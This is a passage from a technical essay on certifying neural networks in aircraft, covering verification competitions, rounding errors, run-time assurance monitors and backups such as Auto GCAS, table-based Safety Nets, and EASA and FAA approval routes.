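Seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The monotonicity and if-then properties are more interesting for certification because they express what an engineer knows about bearings, and a reviewer can trace them to a written requirement. This restores a little of the traceability that learned components lack.

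However, the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near chosen test points. None of the properties shows that the estimate is accurate, so developers still need statistical evidence from a test set. EASA also concluded that the tools need to handle larger networks, and the project did not recommend a particular method.

### A few levels of brightness

The property usually proved for an image network is local robustness, which means that small changes to the brightness of each pixel in one test image do not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same to a person.

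The proofs typically cover changes to each pixel of 1, 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. If a thin cloud dims the runway by 10%, a pixel at level 200 drops by 20 steps, which is outside the largest of these ranges. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along the runway's edge by far more. One set of competition problems covers camera movements instead, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

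A network can also be provably robust but wrong. If the runway network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it may make the same mistake on every image within the range, and the proof will still succeed. Researchers therefore report "certified accuracy", the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within the range. This measure accounts for wrong answers on the test images, but not for images that nobody collected.

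Training a network to be provably robust also tends to lower its ordinary accuracy. The hardest competition set includes classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained to withstand changes of 2 steps had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for 8 steps had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. An accuracy of 57% would be too low to be useful for finding a runway, though that is a different and perhaps easier task.

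Researchers have responded mainly by choosing better sets of inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of encounters, so they do not need test points. For images, researchers can train a generator to apply a realistic change, such as slanting a handwritten digit. The verifier then varies the amount of slant instead of each pixel. The property then covers changes that could actually happen, if the generator imitates them well.

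### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but a flight computer rounds after nearly every operation. A contrived example shows how this can break a proof:

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, *y* equals *x* whenever *x* is between 0 and 1, so a verifier could prove that *y* is at least 0.5 when *x* is 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to one of them changes nothing, and the computer gives *y* = 0.

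Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and rounding usually changes their outputs only slightly. But even a slight change can push an output over the limit if it is already close. The size of the change also depends on the processor and the compiler, as Valot and colleagues found with their helicopter network. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit. If they can show that rounding never changes *y* by more than 0.001, they can prove in exact arithmetic that *y* is at most 1.499, and conclude that it is at most 1.5 on the aircraft. Bak and Tran's rounding method avoids the problem by running the network itself, as long as the tests and the aircraft use the same arithmetic.

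Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations are a separate risk. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but they admitted that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding soundly, at least when it runs on an ordinary processor.

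Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none, but testing them on a few thousand problems can't prove that they have no bugs.

When one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers accept the counterexample if it works. Until 2026 they allowed counterexamples to violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rule, only a counterexample that meets the specification exactly can overturn another tool's proof. An error still goes undetected if every tool wrongly claims a proof.

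Some of the competition's problems test for this. One set contains counterexamples placed where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. Another consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. A more complete remedy would be for a verifier to write out a proof that a small independent program could check. Researchers have built early versions, and Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Until then, a developer who wanted certification credit for a verifier's "proved" result would have to qualify the verifier itself.

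### Replacing the camera with a generator

A closed-loop proof for the runway network would also require engineers to know what image the camera will take from each position, and no equation gives that. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem, because simple geometry gives its network's next inputs from the positions of the aircraft.

A series of studies tried to get around this problem for TaxiNet, a system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. In a 2021 study, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate the images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for everything else that varies in the picture. They then joined this generator to the controller. The combined network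 takes the four numbers instead of a whole image and outputs a steering command, so a verifier can treat it much like one of the ACAS Xu networks and analyse it together with the aircraft's motion.

In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether this combined network's output stays within a stated margin of that of a much simpler controller made of linear pieces. If it does, engineers can study the aircraft's motion with the simple controller and add the margin as an error.

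The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and the camera can take others. Two numbers cannot represent every combination of shadow, rain, worn paint and parked vehicles, and a generator trained on images of sunny afternoons will produce images with similar light and weather. If the freighter's camera has a smear across the lens, the proof no longer applies. A programmer can check with one comparison that a number is within its permitted range, but nobody can write a similar check for whether the generator could have produced a given image. Engineers can, however, measure how closely a sample of real images matches the generated ones.

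Another option is to divide the argument at the network's output. Engineers could prove that the freighter lands safely if the reported runway edges are never wrong by more than, say, one metre. This proof would need only conventional models of the controller and the airframe, not a model of images. They would then estimate from test flights how often the network exceeds that error, and the overall claim would be only as strong as the statistics from those flights.

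## Limiting a learned component with a monitor and a backup

Even after all these tests and proofs, the freighter's two networks will probably give a wrong answer now and then, but engineers can limit its effect on the aeroplane. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function during the flight and switches to a trusted backup before the aeroplane crosses a safety limit. The monitor, the switch and the backup can all be conventional programs. Engineers need their best evidence for these three parts and can accept weaker evidence for the network.

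### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998. A Simplex system has two controllers. One performs well but is too complicated to verify fully. The other is simpler, and engineers certify in advance that it keeps the machine inside a prescribed safety region, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. The system uses the higher-performing controller as long as that is safe.

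The standards body ASTM International published a version of this for uncrewed aircraft in 2017, under the number F3269, and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into five parts:

- **Complex function:** the untrusted part, such as the avoidance network.
- **Input manager:** a filter that rejects invalid data and checks that the rest are consistent.
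- **Safety monitor:** the program that decides whether the aeroplane is about to leave its limits.
- **Switch:** the part that passes on commands from either the complex function or the backup, but never both.
- **Recovery function:** the backup.

The complex function can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a human pilot. A person can also be the backup.

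According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they limit. Wrong advice from the avoidance network could be catastrophic, so its monitor, switch and backup would all need level A assurance. Developers could then retrain the network without repeating most of the level A work. This does not settle whether regulators would give credit for the arrangement. ASTM warns designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a badly designed complex function.

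### Which states the backup can recover from

The design starts with a safety limit, such as staying above the ground. Engineers then work out the states from which the backup can still keep the aeroplane within that limit. A state is a full description of the aeroplane's motion, including its height, speed and direction.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), distinguishes states that respect the limit now from states in which the machine can keep respecting it. In its example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. The tutorial's "safe set" includes only states from which the car can still stop. The monitor has to act while the aeroplane is still in its safe set, so engineers place the switching boundary inside that set.

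*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the Simplex rule as a formula:

*u*_act = *u*_des if the predicted next state is in *C*_S, and *u*_b otherwise

Here *u*_des is the network's command, *u*_b is the backup's command, *u*_act is the command the aeroplane receives, and *C*_S is the safe set. The argument that this works is again by induction. Suppose the aeroplane is in the safe set now. If the network's command would keep it there for the next step, the backup will still work then. If the command would take it out of the set, the backup takes over while the aeroplane can still recover.

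This argument does not depend on how the network works, so the guarantee holds for any network, including a badly trained one. Like the earlier proofs about moving aircraft, the guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the motion, as Hobbs and colleagues warn.

The safe set can be hard to calculate. Engineers can work out a simple fixed region inside it before the flight, so the check in flight needs very little computing. But for complicated motion this region is usually too small, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), so the monitor switches to the backup earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup's manoeuvre continuously during the flight and switch when the simulated recovery only just succeeds. This uses more of the safe set but needs more computing.

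Engineers must also identify where the monitor and the backup both work, because ASTM allows the system to operate only there. If the freighter's terrain map stops at a national border, for example, the ground monitor cannot work beyond it, so the developers must extend the map or forbid the freighter to cross the border.

### Pulling up in 87.5 metres

Suppose one of the freighter's untrusted functions puts it into a dive over flat ground, and it is descending at 50 metres per second. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to take effect, and then gives the aeroplane a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. The height it loses before it stops descending is

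*h* = *vd* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 50 × 0.5 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres

where *v* is the speed of descent, *d* the delay and *a* the acceleration. At a height of exactly 87.5 metres, the aeroplane would just touch the ground. The switching boundary has to be higher than that. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aeroplane can descend another 5 metres between checks, which raises the boundary to 92.5 metres.

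Small changes in the assumptions can greatly increase the distance needed for recovery. With a delay of 1 second, the recovery takes 112.5 metres. If ice or a heavy load instead reduces the acceleration to 15 m/s², it takes about 108 metres. A gentler backup at only 5 m/s² would need 275 metres. During early tests of automatic ground avoidance on a fighter, pilots could override the recovery. A test engineer quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said that an override of only 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet.

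Sensor errors raise the boundary further. Suppose the measured height may be wrong by up to 10 metres, the terrain map by up to 5 metres and the measured speed of descent by up to 2 metres per second. In the worst case, the aeroplane is really descending at 52 metres per second, and recovery takes 26 + 67.6 = 93.6 metres. Adding 15 metres for the height and terrain errors and 5.2 metres for the gap between checks gives a boundary of about 114 metres.

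That is 26 metres more than the aeroplane needs when everything works perfectly, so the monitor will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Suppose that in harmless dives the aeroplane would have levelled off by itself between 0 and 200 metres above the point of no return, with every height in that range equally likely. The monitor would interrupt 13% of those dives with a margin of 26 metres, and 30% with a margin of 60 metres.

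The monitor needs different limits for landing. At a normal landing descent of 3 metres per second, the aircraft needs only about 1.7 metres to recover, but with the 15-metre allowance for errors, the monitor would stop every landing about 17 metres above the runway. The monitor also needs a way to confirm that a runway is below.

An unneeded pull-up can be dangerous, because it might take the freighter into the path of another aircraft. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also tells them to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth, for example by returning control to the network only when the aeroplane is well above the boundary. Some systems change the network's command only as much as safety requires instead of switching fully to a backup, but these can chatter too.

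### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose that the network makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 flight hours, the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of these proposals, and the backup fails in 1 of every 100,000 recoveries. An accident can happen in two ways:

- The monitor misses the proposal: 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- The monitor catches it but the backup fails: 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about 9,000 times lower than for the network alone but still 110 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from unsafe proposals that the monitor misses, so a perfect backup would hardly help. To reach the target with this network, the monitor and backup together could fail on no more than one unsafe proposal in a million.

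Dividing the problem like this makes testing much easier. By the 3/T rule, engineers could support the three figures with about 3,000 flight hours, 30,000 unsafe proposals and 300,000 recoveries, all without a failure. They could run much of this testing in simulation. Supporting the same overall failure rate by testing the whole system would take about 27 million hours.

The calculation leaves out unneeded interventions. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, the backup has to take over ten times as often for these as for real emergencies. If the backup's failures were just as dangerous on those occasions, they would add another 1 in 10 million per hour to the total, nearly doubling it.

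A larger problem is that the estimate needs the monitor's miss rate on the unsafe proposals the network actually makes. Engineers cannot measure the miss rate on other cases and multiply it by the rate of unsafe proposals, because the same conditions may cause both the unsafe proposal and the miss. The independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together for a similar reason. Suppose that 1% of the network's unsafe proposals come from a faulty height reading that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses half of these. Its overall miss rate rises to about 1 in 200, and the accident rate rises to about 5 in a million per hour, more than 40 times the first estimate.

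An F-16V that disappeared at night off Taiwan's east coast on 6 January 2026 shows how a shared cause could arise. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft lacked the automatic ground-avoidance system that American F-16s carry, and the loss led to calls to install it faster. But a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that the system takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. This is one expert's opinion, not an investigation's finding, but it shows that engineers should look for any sensor, computer or map that both the untrusted function and the monitor need.

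### What the F-16's automatic pull-up has achieved

The Taiwanese jet lacked the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which provides the best operational evidence for run-time assurance. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

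Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the smaller count may be older. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but the count of saves does not confirm that figure.

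The backup was essential to this success. Engineers had already put six different warning systems on the F-16, and the accident rate had not changed, according to a programme official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Conscious pilots often found the warnings came too early, and some ignored them or switched them off.

According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch off a system that activates needlessly, and it then can't protect them. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, quotes a test squadron pilot who reported three unneeded pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have about 360 unneeded pull-ups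 a year, compared with about a dozen saves in the system's whole history. The 200 hours is a round assumption, and a test squadron's flying is unusual, so the real number could be much lower.

The development tests recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If these were independent and typical of real emergencies, they support a failure probability below about 1 in 560 at 95% confidence. That is reliable enough to save many pilots who would otherwise almost certainly have died, but the bound is far higher than the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the freighter's backup.

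The untrusted function on these F-16s is also a trained pilot, who very rarely flies towards the ground by mistake. A learned controller might approach the boundary much more often. If it made a hundred times as many unsafe proposals, there would be a hundred times as many accidents with the same monitor and backup.

### Learned taxiing and the X-62A

Researchers have put run-time assurance around learned components too, and taxiing is one of the easier cases. The system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), like TaxiNet, works from camera images. A network of about 100 layers estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and a conventional controller steers. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for failures in a similar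 Boeing system, and eliminated several by retraining the network. Retraining reduces the number of unsafe proposals, but some will remain for a monitor to catch.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes placing a learned component inside the F3269 architecture and, ideally, using formal methods to prove that the architecture permits only safe behaviour. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the architecture should prevent this from affecting safety. Cofer and colleagues applied run-time assurance to learned taxiing in 2020 and later flight-tested the method with a collision-avoidance network, in two papers cited by *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

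Taxiing suits this approach because the backup can nearly always stop the aircraft. Suppose the freighter is rolling at 10 metres per second and has turned 5° towards the runway's edge. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², it needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres to stop, and moves about 2.6 metres closer to the edge as it does. If the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position may be wrong by 3 metres, it has to trigger the brakes when the wheels appear to be 5.6 metres from the edge.

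In this example, the aircraft still needs the network even though the monitor has its own source of position data. A position that may be wrong by 3 metres is too inaccurate for following the centre line, but good enough for stopping before the edge. Because the monitor's task is easier, it can use a simpler and less precise source than the network.

Flying is harder. The US Air Force's X-62A, an experimental version of the F-16, has flown with learned agents at the controls and safety pilots aboard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines the hazards of a similar design for specialised test aircraft. A neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another, and an automatic system intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Other automatic limits confine it to part of its normal range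 of flight conditions, and a safety pilot can take control at any time.

These layers make it much safer to experiment with a network that nobody has fully verified, but they also make a successful flight hard to interpret. If the safety pilot would have prevented an accident, an accident-free flight is weak evidence that the automatic layers were sufficient. To judge the automatic layers, engineers need to know how often each one intervened and whether it did so in time. A result that depends on a pilot aboard does not apply to the freighter, because its supervisor is on the ground and may have a delayed or broken link.

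The modified F-16s of the VENOM programme, which AI agents can also fly, may provide more data. Piloted flights and autonomy tests have begun (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

### Storing the network's mistakes in a table

The monitors described so far track the aeroplane's motion. A network that copies a table allows a more direct check, because engineers can store corrections for the entries it gets wrong, as in the Safety Nets that Werner and colleagues mention. In flight, the computer checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if they don't cover the situation.

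At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two of these, for simplified versions of ACAS X that advise turns and climbs or descents:

| | Turns (HCAS) | Climbs and descents (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | about 2.2 million | about 36 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
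| Memory for networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4 GiB for a version that uses only tables. Current flight computers have hundreds of megabytes of memory. In the system for climbs and descents, stored corrections take up over 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. Both systems answered in well under a thousandth of a second on a desktop processor, while ACAS X needs one answer per second.

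The developers tested the networks on the same data they had trained them on. That would normally be a serious mistake, but here the data included every case in the table, so a poor network only makes the list longer.

The guarantee of 100% correct answers applies only to situations in the table. A real encounter nearly always falls between entries, and the computer rounds it to the nearest one. The table for turns has 41 directions to the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's apparent position by nearly 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near-collision. The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding. An earlier study of Safety Nets checked whole regions between entries, but only for one pair of speeds and with a coarser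 division.

A Safety Net copies the table exactly, including its unsafe advice. So engineers would need to check the closed loop separately, perhaps with Bak and Tran's backward search, which already analyses a system that rounds its inputs.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration is small. The system for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. They estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, more than 20,000 times as many as the demonstration. The method would still work in principle, but nobody has shown that the result would fit on a flight computer.

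### Where a monitor and backup are not enough

A backup can stop a taxiing aircraft, but an aircraft in flight has to come down somewhere. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone whose backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over people. Its operators can accept this because the drone flies over unpopulated land. If the freighter lost its engine at low height over a town, every available manoeuvre might break a safety limit, leaving the monitor with no safe backup to switch to.

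Two backups can also conflict, as when the ground monitor calls for a climb while the avoidance monitor calls for a descent. ASTM requires a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the lower-risk option. The rule ensures that the aeroplane receives a single command, though that command may still be unsafe. Nagarajan and colleagues list this choice among the problems that need more research.

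The runway network raises a different difficulty, because its monitor may need the same information the network is supposed to provide. The monitor could compare the network's output with a satellite position and the runway's surveyed coordinates. If a taxiway is 100 metres from the runway and the position is accurate to 5 metres, this would catch the network mistaking one for the other. But the comparison would not detect a truck on the runway. A second camera and network might, but then part of the monitor is a learned component, and the engineers need level A evidence for the second network instead. The input manager would not help much, since a sharp, well-exposed image of the wrong scene passes the usual checks for invalid data.

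Some harms cannot be written as a limit. Suppose the freighter has to make an emergency landing and a network chooses the field. Engineers can set limits on the slope, the length and the landing speed. But they want the field where the fewest people are likely to get hurt, and finding it means comparing the possible outcomes of every landing within reach. A monitor that checked only the limits would accept a school playing field that met them, even if an empty meadow was also available.

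## Getting a learned component approved and keeping it approved

Even if the freighter's networks, monitors and backups all work, its makers can't put it into commercial service until an aviation authority approves the design. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare how Europe and the United States approach approving learned components. EASA is writing general rules first. The FAA works through applications one at a time and intends to develop broader guidance from what it learns. Both efforts are unfinished, and neither yet offers a clear way to approve a network in a function as critical as the freighter's.

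### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the agency's latest guidance, describes their subdivisions.

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
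| 1A | Improves what a person can perceive | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach a goal | Can override it at any moment |
| 2B | Acts automatically towards a goal it shares with a person | Can override it at any moment |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in when the system raises an alert |
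| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

These AI levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do, and a higher AI level doesn't always mean a higher assurance level. A network that controlled the cabin temperature with nobody watching would be at AI level 3B, but its failure would only cause discomfort, so it might need level D assurance or none. A network that points out other aircraft to a pilot is at AI level 1A. If the pilot comes to trust it and looks out of the window less, a missed aircraft could lead to a collision, and the assurance level would have to reflect that risk.

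The AI level of the freighter's avoidance network depends on how it is supervised. If the supervisor follows the flight and can override each turn, the network is at level 2. If the supervisor steps in only after an alert, it is at 3A. If the radio link fails, it is in effect working at 3B. The assurance level stays at A in all three cases, because a turn towards another aircraft may be fatal whoever is supervising. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

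### Europe's rules so far

The European Union's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. It also amends the basic aviation law so that EASA has to work those requirements into its own rules. EASA published its first proposal for doing so, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (AI levels 1 and 2) and contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

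EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's list of regulations to amend includes those on crew licences, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground handling. Progress has been slow. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to them and issue the second proposal. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show this phase of the work ending in 2027.

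Applicants who can't wait for binding rules rely on EASA's concept papers, in which the agency explains what it expects. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly encoded knowledge and logic. It also covers AI level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is elsewhere or absent altogether.

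The freighter probably belongs in that new material. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA would let either a remote person who responds to alerts or an independent monitoring system replace a person who watches continuously at level 3. The independent system sounds much like the monitors in run-time assurance, and it raises the same problem of finding something to compare the runway network's answer with.

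Concept papers are not law, but EASA can make the expectations in them binding on a particular project by issuing special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. EASA says it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

### Why level C is the limit

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's earlier guidance had three restrictions. EASA would not initially accept a learned component that included items at assurance level A or B. Developers had to finish training the component before it was used, and they had to use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. A component would not get a lower assurance level merely because it was part of a larger system.

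The first restriction exists because the industry has little operating experience with learned components and no accepted techniques for assuring them in the most critical functions. EASA has not justified the limit with statistics, but a simple calculation gives about the same limit. By the 3/T rule, it takes about 3,000 hours without a failure to support the rate allowed for a minor failure condition (level D), and 300,000 hours for a major one (level C). A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect 300,000 hours in one year, but they would need a century for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

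Testing can't show that conventional software is reliable enough for level A either, but its developers can offer traceable requirements and a long service record, which developers of neural networks don't have.

Some of the hours for level C could come from "shadow operations", in which a network runs during real flights but controls nothing. EASA's proposed third issue allows for these, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. They suit an adviser better than the avoidance network, because if the aeroplane doesn't make the turns the network advises, it never reaches the positions those turns would have led to. Bak and Tran found their near-collisions by following the advice second by second.

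EASA has since widened the range of training methods it considers. Waller's slides list supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning among the techniques that need guidance, and the proposed third issue covers reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether EASA still excludes levels A and B, because it neither repeated nor withdrew the exclusion when it announced the 2025 proposal and the 2026 concept paper.

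The third issue contains a new way to lower an assurance level. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, not the accidents it prevents. Under "net safety benefit", as the essay describes it, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could drop by one assurance level. A dedicated EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a minimum level.

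If EASA keeps its exclusion but allows the reduction, a hazardous function could move from level B to level C, where EASA does accept networks. A camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft might qualify if it prevented many more collisions than it caused. But the developers would have to measure both numbers, and collisions are so rare that they would have to rely mostly on simulation. The freighter would not benefit, because the worst failures of both its networks are catastrophic.

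The freighter's makers would do better to argue from the design of the whole system. If a level A monitor and backup can catch every dangerous command, the makers might persuade an authority that the network needs less assurance. EASA's third restriction does not obviously forbid this. It rules out a lower level "simply because" the component sits inside something larger, and an independent monitor is a better reason. Britain's Military Aviation Authority also looks to system design for a solution. In *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), it tells developers that it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the difficulties of assuring AI "without architectural mitigation", which means arranging the rest of the system to limit the harm.

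### A network that suggests cruising altitudes

The best-documented American case is the neural network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend cruising altitudes. The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel usually depends on its weight, the wind and the temperature. The network does the job of an older algorithm with much less computing, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation.

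Collins and the FAA picked this function because its failures would do little harm. A bad recommendation wastes fuel, and a pilot can reject an absurd one, so the function needs only level D assurance. This let them concentrate on what evidence a network requires.

The FAA handles new questions like this through issue papers, which record how a particular applicant will show that it meets the regulations. Collins began with a white paper on three subjects, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list:

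- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure and tools
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements on the advisory function

The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that documents it under special project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment. The network had to meet its full assurance level even though it was only one part of the software.

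What the FAA approved in that paper is a way of producing evidence. Equipment that uses the network still has to meet the agreed requirements, and the agreement covers this use only. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows existing processes can certify a learned algorithm if the applicant supplies enough supporting data. (Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins.)

That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of function, but the adviser avoids nearly all the difficulties of the freighter's networks. Unlike the runway network, the adviser copies an algorithm that engineers can check it against, is exempt at level D from the traceability and coverage objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues could not meet, and has a permitted failure rate high enough to test directly.

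### What the FAA wants applicants to measure

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains principles instead of detailed rules. The FAA advises applicants to use the existing safety process wherever it works, start with low-criticality functions, and gain experience where the risk is lower, such as in experimental aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and cargo flights. The freighter is uncrewed and carries cargo, which may help it get an early trial but would not reduce the risk to people on the ground. The FAA also cautions against describing AI as though it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

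In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that it expects applicants to write requirements for. For the cruise adviser, they might look like this:

- **Precision:** how closely the network's altitudes agree with those in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what it recommends inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
- **Expected error:** the average number of feet by which it will be wrong in service.
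- **Confidence:** how sure the engineers are, statistically, of that figure.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the altitude moves if, say, the stated weight changes by 1%.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover every permitted combination of weight, wind and temperature.

The FAA calls output inside the design domain "intended behaviour" and output outside it "unintended". The wording is slightly odd because a runway network that reports a taxiway as a runway on a clear day, well within its domain, is showing intended behaviour with a very large error. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only at the edges of the domain would miss this case, which is the most dangerous.

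A company can get the expected error and the confidence by testing the network on held-out data and applying Hoeffding's inequality. The cruise adviser's network probably has few inputs, so a verifier could prove a limit on its sensitivity. EASA asks for much of the same evidence under different names, including "quantifiable generalisation bounds", so a company could often use one set of tests for both authorities.

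They differ more over how much weight to give the development process. The FAA accepts DO-178C for conventional software, but for networks it wants measurements of the finished product. These positions are consistent because a new process for networks would not have decades of service behind it, as the process for conventional software does.

### The joint standard and its missed dates

Both authorities expect to use a common standard eventually. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE will call it ARP6983, and EUROCAE ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft.

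The draft adds a layer between the standards for systems and those for software and hardware. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. For the freighter's runway network, the constituent would include the code that crops and resizes each camera image and the code that converts the network's numbers into runway edges. This boundary is sensible because a cropping mistake can produce wrong runway edges just as easily as bad weights can.

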